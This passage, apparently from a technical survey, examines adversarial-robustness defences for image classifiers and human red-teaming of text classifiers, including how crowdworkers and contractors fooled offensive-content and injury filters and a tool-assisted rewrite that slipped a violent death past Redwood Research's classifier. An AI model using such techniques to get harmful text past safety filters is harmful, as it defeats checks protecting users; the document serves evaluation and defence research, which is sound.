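Diffusion purification scales the image's pixels to between −1 and 1, multiplies them by √α, and adds Gaussian noise with variance 1 − α. It then runs the diffusion model's reverse process, which removes the noise in small steps, and gives the result to the classifier. On CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9 with a standard noise schedule, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 brightness levels. The attack changes each pixel by at most 8 levels, so the noise largely hides these changes, while the outline of the object remains visible.

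Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked pictures closer together. With too little noise, some of the attack survives. But noise also removes the features that identify the object, so with too much, the diffusion model may turn the picture into something else. In their tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as they added more noise, while robust accuracy rose and then fell.

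With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's reported accuracy was 89.02% on clean images and 70.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra images had 65.24% on the same test. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, DiffPure had 67.79% clean accuracy and 40.93% robust accuracy at 4/255. Its robust accuracy was about three points higher than that of the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the comparison.

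DiffPure also seemed to protect against several kinds of attack at once, because its training didn't target any particular one. On CIFAR-10, it kept 70.9% accuracy against changes with an L2 norm of up to 1 and 55.0% against attacks that slightly bend the picture. A network adversarially trained on per-pixel changes kept 19.2% and 4.8%, respectively.

Purification was slow because the reverse process for CIFAR-10 takes about 100 steps, each requiring a pass through the diffusion model. Classifying one picture took 10.56 seconds on a V100 GPU, compared with 0.055 seconds without purification. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that this rules out real-time use.

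### Retesting defences that work at query time

A few months before DiffPure appeared, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine defences that optimise the image or the network while answering a query. All nine were less robust than their inventors had reported. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for seven of them, and the last column shows how the underlying classifier does without the defence.

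| Defence | Time per query | Reported | Retested | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 176 times | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Self-supervised purification | 518 times | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Contrastive purification | 407 times | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| HD | 46 times | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| AID-purifier | 40 times | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Anti-adversary | 8 times | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
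| SODEF | 2 times | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |

Most of the high reported figures come from defences built on adversarially trained classifiers, so the developer had already done the computationally intensive training. Four of these defences slowed the classifier down and made it slightly less robust.

Anti-adversary is a clear case of gradient masking. It changes the picture to make the classifier more confident in the answer it was already going to give. This almost never changes the answer, so it rarely corrects a mistake, but it shrinks the gradients that gradient-based attacks follow. Croce and colleagues tested it with an attack that uses only the predicted label, and the attack did equally well with and without the defence.

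ADP is the closest of the nine to DiffPure. It adds noise to the picture, then uses a trained network to remove the noise in ten steps. Its inventors had attacked it with BPDA, the technique Athalye and colleagues used against thermometer encoding. Here BPDA computes slopes as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. Croce and colleagues instead computed the slopes through the purifier itself and averaged them over 200 random runs, and robust accuracy fell by more than half.

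Nie and colleagues had tried to compute the true slopes for DiffPure. Computing them directly requires storing the intermediate results of every denoising step, which takes too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which reconstructs those results by solving a second equation backwards. The slopes are exact in theory, but in practice their accuracy depends on how accurately the computer solves the equation.

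Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found a better approximation. Their attack removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the intermediate results fit in memory and the program can compute the slopes directly. They ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged over 20 random runs at each step. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when PGD used the adjoint method. Other defences lost even more of their apparent robustness:

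| Defence | BPDA attack | Direct slopes |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP, another diffusion purifier | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO, a purifier without diffusion | 47.18% | 0.00% |

The result for ADP is almost the same as the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues found separately, which makes the lower figures more credible.

BPDA assumes that a purifier returns something close to its input, and it fails against diffusion purifiers because they don't. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared several purifiers on clean pictures and found that diffusion models change even these considerably. Blurring and JPEG compression return something close to the original, so BPDA works well against them. The paper also found that purification rarely restores an attacked picture to its original form. It mostly smooths the perturbation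 into a more consistent direction, so some of the attacker's influence may remain.

DiffPure had passed a common check for gradient masking. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left it with 85.42% accuracy, so it was weaker than the white-box attacks, as it should be. But this check can't detect when all the attacks are too weak. In the original work, robust accuracy dropped from 70.64% to 39.86% when Nie and colleagues used a reverse process without randomness. They took this as evidence that randomness helps the defence, but it was also a better hint that the attacks were too weak, because randomness makes a defence harder to test.

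AutoAttack also overestimated DiffPure's robustness. Even with the better gradients, Lee and Kim measured 63.60% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.84% under PGD. Studies that rank DiffPure above adversarial training based on AutoAttack scores are therefore misleading. DiffPure's accuracy under PGD is about level with that of the 2017 network from Mądry and colleagues and far below the current record of 73.71%.

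The claim that DiffPure protects against more than one kind of change held up better. In Lee and Kim's retest, it kept 79.45% accuracy against L2 changes of up to 0.5. That is a useful advantage over a network trained only on per-pixel attacks, although the retest did not include attacks that bend the picture.

Later estimates are similar or lower. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another estimate of 45.83% and agrees that early studies exaggerated the gains. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a purifier with nine denoising steps, starting from 64 correctly classified pictures. After 100 PGD steps, the worst-case estimate was 14.1%, or nine of the 64 pictures. The purifier was weakened, and its random output can be wrong even without an attack, so the result doesn't show that full DiffPure would do as badly. The test took two days on two A100 GPUs, or about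 an hour and a half of GPU time per picture.

Because attacks on purifiers take so much computation, researchers usually test them on a small sample. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) and *NADD* (2026) both introduce new purifiers and test them on 512 pictures, using PGD with averaging over random runs, as Lee and Kim recommended. At a robust accuracy near 50%, this sample size gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. Small differences in score are therefore weak evidence that one purifier is better than another, and a stronger attack could lower all the scores.

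### When retraining takes less computation

A purifier avoids adversarial training, but the saving shrinks with every query. Suppose a developer has 50,000 training pictures and would train a classifier for 100 epochs. By the earlier count, in units of one forward pass, ten-step TRADES training adds 24 units per picture to an ordinary update. Suppose also that purification adds 100 passes to each query, as DiffPure does on CIFAR-10:

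```
extra training     24 × 100 epochs × 50,000 pictures  =  120 million passes
break-even point   120 million / 100 passes per query  =  1.2 million queries
```

After 1.2 million queries, the purifier has used more computation than adversarial training would have. A service that classifies ten pictures a second would reach that point in about 33 hours.

This calculation assumes that a pass through the diffusion model takes as much computation as a pass through the classifier, that the adversarially trained network is no larger than the ordinary one, and that the developer needs just one training run. It also treats the purifier as free. Changing the assumptions moves the break-even point a long way:

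| Assumption | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| Base case | 1.2 million queries |
| Purification takes 190 times as long as classification, as measured for DiffPure | about 635,000 queries |
| The alternative is one-step adversarial training, which adds 2 units per picture | 100,000 queries |
| Each query is a smoothed vote of 100 copies, with one denoising pass per copy | about 600,000 queries |
| Each query needs a certificate based on 100,000 copies | about 600 queries |
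| Adversarial training uses 500 million pictures, as in the record CIFAR-10 run | 120 million queries |

The last row favours purification only on computation, because the network from that run is far more robust than DiffPure.

If no suitable purifier exists, the developer has to train one. Training a diffusion model takes about 3 passes per picture, so with a network the same size as the classifier, 800 epochs on the 50,000 pictures would take 120 million passes. That would use up the whole saving before the first query. However, one diffusion model can protect many classifiers that work on the same kind of picture. If ten classifiers share it, each one's share of the training compute is a tenth, but every query still has to be purified.

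The extra training also happens once, before anyone uses the classifier, whereas purification makes every user wait. Faster hardware would shorten the ten-second delay measured for DiffPure, but an adversarially trained network would still run about as fast as an ordinary one of the same size. Purification is therefore most useful for someone who can't retrain the classifier, such as a customer of a commercial image service, or who has few pictures to check and can wait.

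## Modifying a trained classifier after the fact

A developer can also change a trained classifier by altering its weights, intermediate values or outputs. Some of these changes recover part of the clean accuracy that a classifier lost in adversarial training, and they have held up well in tests so far. Others are meant to make an ordinary classifier robust, but most claims that they do so have failed under stronger attacks.

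### Pruning and randomising activations

The simplest changes require only the trained network. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) change its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Each time the network classifies a picture, their method randomly sets some activations to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. The idea comes from game theory, where a player often does best by acting unpredictably.

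At each layer, the program draws r activations at random, with larger ones more likely to come up, and keeps every activation it has drawn at least once. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the formulas:

```
chance per draw      p  =  |h| / (sum of |h| over the layer)
chance of survival   q  =  1 − (1 − p)^r
new value               =  h / q  if the activation survives, otherwise 0
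```

Suppose a layer has activations of 6, 3 and 1, and the program makes three draws. It has a 94%, 66% and 27% chance of keeping each one, and it scales those it keeps up to 6.4, 4.6 and 3.7. Averaged over many runs, each activation keeps its original value, so the network still works on ordinary pictures. For the same reason, a change to a picture that fools the original network will often fool the pruned one.

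*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) confirms this. The attack that Athalye and colleagues used against the defence mostly failed on a correctly implemented version. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to about 8/255, it produced the attacker's chosen wrong class less than half the time, even after 10,000 steps. Attacks prepared on the original, unpruned network succeeded 70% of the time, a sign of gradient masking. The repaired attack runs the network with pruning but computes the gradients as if there were none.

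Some related defences can't simply be added to a finished network because they also apply randomness during training. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes two, one that drops activations regardless of their size and another that adds random noise before each convolutional layer.

Quantising activations, which rounds them to a few levels, can mask gradients in the same way as thermometer encoding. Croce and Hein found that rescaling the output scores can also mask gradients.

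*MeanSparse* (2024) starts from an adversarially trained network. It records the mean and spread of each channel (the activations that one filter produces) over the training pictures, then replaces any activation close to its channel's mean with that mean. If the mean is 2 and the blocked range extends 0.1 either way, every value from 1.9 to 2.1 becomes 2, and an attacker has to move the activation outside that range to have any effect. The slope inside the blocked range is zero, so a fair test needs an attack that works around it.

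### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) makes the most ambitious recent claim, reporting about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 figure was comparable with the top three models at the time, and the CIFAR-100 figure was about five points above the best. The defence fine-tunes an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 using only unattacked images, so it isn't purely post-hoc.

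The program makes versions of each picture that are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide. It adds noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour, enlarges the versions to the original size and stacks them into a single input. The network also gets extra classifiers that take its intermediate layers as input. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the intermediate layers still mostly indicate a dog.

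A method called CrossMax combines the layers' answers so that one very confident layer can't outvote the rest. Suppose three layers score a picture of a dog, and an attacker has fooled the third:

| | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 1.7 | 4 |

Averaging the scores gives "car". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all its scores, which leaves dog and car scores of (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−10, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest score, which is now zero for both. Finally, it takes the median for each class, 0 for dog and −1 for car, so the answer is "dog". With many layers, CrossMax can use another rank, such as the third-highest score.

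The defence also passed an informal test. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered pictures to make the network give a chosen answer, the changes looked to people like the chosen class. Adversarially trained networks often behave this way, and gradient masking would normally make such clear changes hard to find. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model is usually robust if its adversarial examples make sense to people.

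Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and attacked 100 test pictures from each dataset. Their AutoAttack scores matched those in the code's documentation. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's higher figures came from larger models and longer training runs, which they had not released. The retest then strengthened the attack step by step:

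| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Prepared on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Slopes averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while preparing the attack. The attackers, using only existing techniques, found changes that fooled this simpler network and then used them on the real defence. This worked better than attacking the defence directly, so gradient masking accounted for much of the protection that CrossMax seemed to give.

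The first version of the retest had a serious bug. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture. After ten stages, the total change could reach ten times the limit. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reported changes of up to 160/255 and argued that the defence kept some robustness when attacks stayed within the budget. The corrected figures above partly support him, since an ordinary network scores zero. But 11% is far below the original claim, and below the 44% that the public PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues keeps under AutoAttack.

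Fort and Lakshminarayanan also reported about 78% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100 after adding light adversarial training. The retest did not cover those models because neither they nor their training code were public. AutoAttack greatly overestimated the robustness of the version without adversarial training, so these figures are weak evidence.

### Mixing an accurate classifier with a robust one

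A developer who already has a robust classifier can combine it with an ordinary one to recover some clean accuracy. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, take a weighted average of the two classifiers' probabilities:

```
mixed(x)  =  (1 − α) · g(x)  +  α · h(x)
```

Here g is the ordinary classifier, h is the robust one, and α is the weight on h. Suppose α is 0.8, which leaves a weight of 0.2 on g. An attacker alters a picture of a dog so that g gives 100% to cat, while h gives 70% to dog and 20% to cat. The mixture gives dog 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56 and cat 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.36, so it still classifies the picture as a dog.

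On an unaltered picture of a cat, h might wrongly give 45% to dog and 35% to cat. If g is certain the picture shows a cat, the mixture gives 36% to dog and 48% to cat, which corrects the mistake.

h determines the answer whenever its first choice leads its second by at least (1 − α)/α, which is 0.25 here. If the lead is smaller, g can change the answer. If α is less than a half, the required lead is more than 1, which is impossible, so an attacker who controls g can always determine the answer. Bai and colleagues mix probabilities instead of raw scores because a probability can't exceed 1, which limits how much g can contribute when it is fooled.

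The method works because robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong about unaltered pictures. Ordinary classifiers lack this property and are often extremely confident in the wrong answers that attacks produce.

Bai and colleagues also trained a small network to choose α for each picture based on signs of an attack. On CIFAR-100, the combined system reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% under AutoAttack. They included an attack designed to lower α, since an attacker can target the small network too. But this network has to be trained on attacked pictures, and it may not detect kinds of attack it wasn't trained on.

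A newer method, *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), avoids this extra training. It uses a fixed α and increases the difference in confidence between the robust classifier's right and wrong answers. It standardises the robust classifier's scores, shifts them down, brings negative values close to zero, raises the results to a power and multiplies them by a constant. With the paper's CIFAR-100 settings, scores of 5 and 3 for the top two classes become about 26 and 0.2, while scores of 3 and 2.5 become about 0.2 and almost zero. The robust classifier therefore decides the first case, and the ordinary one can decide the second.

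The shift, power and multiplier are the only new numbers besides α. To choose them, the program attacks the robust classifier once on 1,000 pictures, which took about an hour on one GPU for CIFAR-100 and just under three hours for ImageNet. It then tries 512 combinations of settings, which took less than ten seconds on a laptop.

The results below give clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack. The last column gives the extra computation per image compared with the robust classifier alone.

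| Data | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier | Mixture | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50%, 0.00% | 93.27%, 71.07% | 95.19%, 69.71% | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38%, 0.00% | 75.22%, 42.67% | 83.08%, 41.80% | 39% |
| ImageNet | 86.18%, 0.00% | 78.92%, 59.56% | 81.48%, 58.50% | 101% |

The robust ImageNet classifier here, a Swin-L from another team, is more robust than the best one Huang and colleagues trained.

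The trade-off is favourable, especially on CIFAR-100, where the mixture gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the mixture makes fewer mistakes on CIFAR-100 than the robust classifier unless attackers alter more than 90% of the images. The threshold is 59% for CIFAR-10 and 71% for ImageNet.

These figures come from the method's inventors, Bai and colleagues, but they did use adaptive attacks. MixedNUTS uses only the ordinary classifier's predicted class, which has no gradient, so the attack takes its gradients from a smoother version of the mixture. An attack using gradients through the score transformation left 42.97% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and Square Attack then broke 12 images that the other attacks had missed. When the attack bypassed most of the transformation, accuracy fell to 41.80% and Square Attack broke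 no more images.

Bai and colleagues chose the CIFAR-100 settings so that the robust classifier would keep a sufficient lead on 98.5% of the attacked pictures it got right. That would give an accuracy of 42.0% on attacked pictures, close to the measured 41.8%.

Mixing also makes it easier to adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Each new balance requires another adversarial training run with TRADES, but only a new search for settings with MixedNUTS. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, mixtures of an ordinary network and one TRADES network offered better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than TRADES networks trained for intermediate balances. A TRADES network as large as the mixture did no better than the smaller ones, though Bai and colleagues suspect that its training schedule didn't suit its size.

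### Averaging the weights of robust networks

A mixture has to run two networks for every picture. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, instead average the weights of several networks to make a single one, known as a model soup:

```
θ  =  w₁ · θ₁  +  w₂ · θ₂  +  …  +  wₙ · θₙ        with  w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1
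```

Each θ is a network's full list of weights, and each w is that network's share. The networks must have a common origin, because weights in the same position in two independently trained networks may serve unrelated functions. Croce and colleagues therefore train one robust network and fine-tune copies of it against other kinds of attack, for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 or about one on ImageNet. This requires some adversarial training, but making a new soup from the finished copies requires none. The short fine-tuning works poorly if the original network isn't robust.

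On CIFAR-10, soups combined robustness to attacks under a per-pixel limit, an L2 limit, and a limit on the sum of all the changes. The best soup correctly classified 42.0% of pictures under all three kinds of attack, compared with 47.2% for a network trained on all three at once. However, a developer can change a soup's balance between the attacks later without further training.

A soup can also be more robust than the networks combined to make it. When Croce and colleagues combined 90% of a network trained on per-pixel attacks with 10% of its L2 copy, the soup withstood per-pixel attacks better than the original network did. On ImageNet, the best result came from giving the original network a share above 100% and its copy a negative share.

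Soups can also improve accuracy on unattacked pictures that differ from the training data. Croce and colleagues mixed three robust ImageNet networks with an ordinary one in 460 different proportions and picked the best mix for each of eight test sets. These included sketches, blurred or noisy photographs, and pictures whose shape and texture suggest different objects. The chosen soups averaged 64.24% accuracy, compared with 55.84% for an ordinary network and 56.09% for an adversarially trained one.

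That comparison favours the soups because Croce and colleagues chose the shares using labelled pictures from each test set, usually 1,000, though about 100 would have been enough to find a good soup. When they used a single soup for all eight sets, average accuracy was 59.46%. Averaging the outputs of the four networks gave 60.02%, but required four times as much computation per picture.

Croce and colleagues measured robust accuracy with 40-step PGD, a weaker test than full AutoAttack. Gradient masking is less of a concern here than with CrossMax, because a soup is a standard network with no added randomness or special way of combining answers.

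### Testing a post-hoc claim

The best first test is to attack the classifier with and without the modification. If the original classifier was robust, adversarial training probably accounts for most of the modified classifier's score. If the original scored zero, the whole score depends on the modification, and is more likely to reflect weak attacks than a new source of robustness. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks have broken almost every earlier defence of this kind, apart from adversarial training and methods with a mathematical guarantee.

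An attack on a modified classifier needs to account for the modification. The attacker can remove or simplify the new component while computing the changes to the input, average over any randomness, and take many more steps than usual. If changes computed on the simplified classifier work better against the full defence than changes computed on the full defence itself, the new component is masking gradients.

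Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the original attack could find adversarial examples that were known to exist. They retrained the network's last layer so that every picture had a wrongly classified neighbour within the budget, and then ran the attack. A sound attack should find such a neighbour every time, but the one used to support "Ensemble everything everywhere" found one only 60% of the time. Running this test first would have shown that the 72% figure was unreliable.

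*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) warns that testing at only one budget can also mislead, because a failed attack and a robust classifier give the same score. Accuracy should fall towards zero as the budget grows.

Errors in the attack software can make a defence look stronger or weaker than it is. Zhang and colleagues began saving the altered pictures and testing the defence on them with a separate program after Fort found the bug in their first attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) draws on tests of 102 attacks and reports that AutoPGD was close to the best attack in one software library but performed far worse in another. A developer who used the weaker version could overestimate a defence's robustness.

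Automated checks for gradient masking help but can't settle whether a defence depends on it. The check in *Auto-ART* (2026) caught 11 of 12 known cases, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can depend on masking without showing any of the five common warning signs they examined.

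## Human labour: writing and labelling adversarial examples

A program that attacks images can keep the original label, because a shift of 8/255 per pixel rarely makes a horse look like a dog. In text, the size of an edit doesn't reliably indicate whether the meaning has changed. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, gave this as a reason why automatic attacks are harder to use on language, and paid people to write the attacks instead. Someone also has to judge each attack, because a changed sentence may need a different label.

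### Build it, break it, fix it

To build a classifier that detects offensive messages in conversation, Dinan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that developers can adapt to many tasks, on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They then asked crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, to "beat the system". A worker scored a point by writing a message that the classifier marked as safe but the worker considered offensive, meaning not acceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger. Each worker could score up to five points, with two tries at each. After every 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier and had the workers attack the new version.

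The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. They also had to use less profanity, which appeared in 1.2% of the offensive messages in the third round, compared with about 18% of those written without trying to fool a classifier. They relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

To check whether the attacks mattered, Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 ordinary offensive messages and trained a second classifier on them. The table gives F1 scores for the offensive class, which combine the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

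| Extra training messages | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary messages | Adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Adversarial | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The original classifier's score of zero is by design, since every adversarial message had fooled it. Training on adversarial messages helped much more against attack than training on the same number of ordinary ones, but it also made the classifier too quick to flag messages. On Wikipedia comments, 29% of its warnings were false alarms, up from 15%.

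The improvement also depended on the kind of attack. Dinan and colleagues next showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless alone but not as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" Against the classifier from the third round, the average score rose to 2.89. The researchers collected another 3,000 messages of this kind. They mention bonuses for good effort but give no pay rates.

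### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

Nie, Williams and colleagues collected attacks on a much larger scale in *Adversarial NLI* (2019). Their task was natural language inference, where a model reads a passage and a sentence and decides whether the passage supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. One passage described the assassination of a Mexican journalist, and a worker wrote that another person had "laid waste to" him. The passage supports this, but the model missed the idiom and answered "neither".

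Workers had up to five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later ones. When a sentence fooled the model, at least two other people checked the label, and a third settled disagreements. Pay rose as the rounds got harder, and workers earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled the model and passed the check. The main published account of the pay doesn't include the amounts.

| Round | Examples | Confirmed model errors | Average time per confirmed error |
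|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,946 | 18.3% | 199 seconds |
| 2 | 47,460 | 8.1% | 355 seconds |
| 3 | 102,859 | 8.6% | 284 seconds |

The third round took less time than the second partly because it added new kinds of passage, such as news and fiction. Its average on Wikipedia passages alone was 337 seconds. Multiplying the number of confirmed errors by the time each one took gives roughly 1,300 hours of writing, not including the checkers' time. Nine in ten examples were not confirmed errors, but the researchers kept many of these for training, although they found confirmed errors much more useful.

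RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, had 31.1% accuracy on the adversarial test set after training on standard datasets, slightly worse than guessing among three answers. Adding the adversarial examples and one other dataset to its training raised this to 53.7%, while its accuracy on the standard tests stayed the same or rose slightly. The gain didn't come only from having more data. When Nie, Williams and colleagues replaced some of the standard training examples with an equal number of adversarial ones, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 72.6% on first-round attacks and from 27.1% to 42.0% on third-round attacks.

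Much of this improvement could come from patterns in how people phrase true and false statements. The researchers trained another RoBERTa on only the second sentence of each example, without the passage. It scored 46.3% on the second round and 42.8% on the third, compared with 48.9% and 44.4% for the full model. They interpret the similar scores as a sign of how hard the test is, but the scores also mean that the full model gained almost nothing from reading the passage in those rounds.

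*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into a public website where people attack a model live and others check the results. Its first four tasks were language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech. The organisers hired and trained analysts for the hate speech task because the judgments were too complex for crowdworkers. The organisers expected expert linguists to become essential as models improved, since untrained people could no longer fool a model easily. Workers wrote more varied attacks on the sentiment classifier when they edited a real review than when they started from scratch.

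*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) lists drawbacks of collecting data this way. The examples depend on the model under attack, they can give rare cases too much weight, and writers may concentrate on a few of the model's weaknesses. Adversarial NLI's results support the first criticism. Workers wrote its third round against RoBERTa. XLNet, trained on the same data, scored 48.3% on that round compared with RoBERTa's 44.4%, although RoBERTa did better on the standard tests. A developer who changes models may therefore need to pay for new attacks.

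### Redwood Research's injury classifier

The workers in these projects could still fool the models fairly often. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether training on human attacks could make failures extremely rare. They chose a simple task as a stand-in for settings where one failure would be a catastrophe. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must not describe anyone being injured. A classifier estimates the probability that the new sentence describes an injury, and the program rejects the sentence if that probability is above a threshold.

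The classifier was a language model with 304 million weights. Ziegler and colleagues first trained it on 166,210 snippets of fan fiction, about 10% of which contained an injury. Then they attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each one:

| Round | Method | Training snippets | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors write attacks by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | GPT-3, a language model, paraphrases earlier attacks | 12,514 | 21% |
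| 3 | Contractors rewrite snippets with a software tool | 4,904 | 62% |

In the first and third rounds, a contractor could submit a snippet once the classifier's estimated probability of an injury fell below 5%. Other people then labelled it. The last column shows that many snippets were not real failures of the classifier, because they never contained an injury or had lost it in the paraphrase.

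The tool used gradients to highlight the words that most affected the classifier's estimate. When a contractor clicked on a word, a menu listed plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the estimate. The contractor could keep changing words until the snippet passed the classifier, while making sure that someone in the story still got hurt. This is a little like PGD, except that a person chooses each step and checks that the correct label stays the same.

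After the third round, contractors attacked the original and final classifiers, with and without the tool. The table gives the average time per successful attack and the hours that 4,904 attacks would take at that speed.

| | Original classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes, 1,063 hours | 26 minutes, 2,125 hours |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes, 1,635 hours | 44 minutes, 3,596 hours |

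The tool therefore saved more than a third of the work, and adversarial training doubled the work an attacker had to do. The 95% confidence interval for the 44-minute figure is 31 to 67 minutes.

The hours probably overstate the time the third round took. Contractors in the timed test had to push the classifier's estimate below about 0.2%, which is much harder than the 5% limit they had when writing the training snippets. Also, only 62% of those snippets contained an injury, so the round produced about 3,000 successful attacks, which would take about 660 hours at 13 minutes each.

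Even so, labour probably cost far more than computing in this project. Training the classifiers took 100 runs of 12 hours each on one V100 GPU, which would cost about $3,000 at the Google Cloud price quoted earlier. Ziegler and colleagues didn't know what the contractors earned, because another company employed them, but at an assumed wage of $20 an hour, 1,063 hours of writing would cost about $21,000.

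Labelling the snippets also took a lot of work. To measure how often the classifiers missed injuries in ordinary stories, Ziegler and colleagues had two people label each of 100,033 new snippets. At ten seconds per label, this test alone would have taken about 560 hours. The adversarial snippets, which took the longest to write, were also the hardest to judge. The two labels disagreed on 10.2% of them, compared with 0.4% of the snippets from ordinary stories.

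### What the classifier had learned

The large test contained 2,447 injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of them. Both rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but this hardly mattered because the program could generate another. When people compared stories filtered by the final classifier with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered version almost as often as the unfiltered one.

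Two misses in 2,447 are too few to show whether adversarial training helped on ordinary stories. The 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the training could have made misses several times rarer or more common without changing the count much.

The results against the attacks were better evidence of progress. The final classifier caught most of the tool-assisted attacks that had fooled earlier versions. Attacks written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that training had removed old weaknesses without adding many new ones.

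Redwood Research later took a much less favourable view in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). The project had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, but it "fell well short". After publication, a member of the team took about 40 minutes with the tool to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough for it to pass.

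The organisation also suspected that much of the measured gain was limited to text written with the tool. The classifier may have learned to recognise telltale signs of such text and flag it more readily, without getting better at detecting injuries elsewhere. If so, the doubling from 13 to 26 minutes is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against a different attacker. FGSM training failed in a similar way, because networks learned to resist the attack they trained on but remained vulnerable to others.

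Redwood Research blamed several of its own choices:

- The contractors' instructions rewarded low estimates, so they wrote borderline cases. In one, a character only hints that her companion slit somebody's throat the day before. Training on these taught the classifier little about obvious injuries.
- The researchers updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so contractors could repeat a trick that worked. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining would have forced them to find new ones.
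- The classifier was too small to learn much from about 6,000 human-written examples. With a threshold of 50%, it still called more than 99% of a held-out set of rewrites harmless, although people had labelled most such rewrites as injuries.

These explanations are plausible, but Redwood Research didn't test the remedies. It presented the project as evidence that robustness will be hard to achieve, not as proof that the approach fails. The remedies would also require more labour, because each retrained classifier needs new attacks and each new attack takes longer to find.

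### Effects on the people who write attacks

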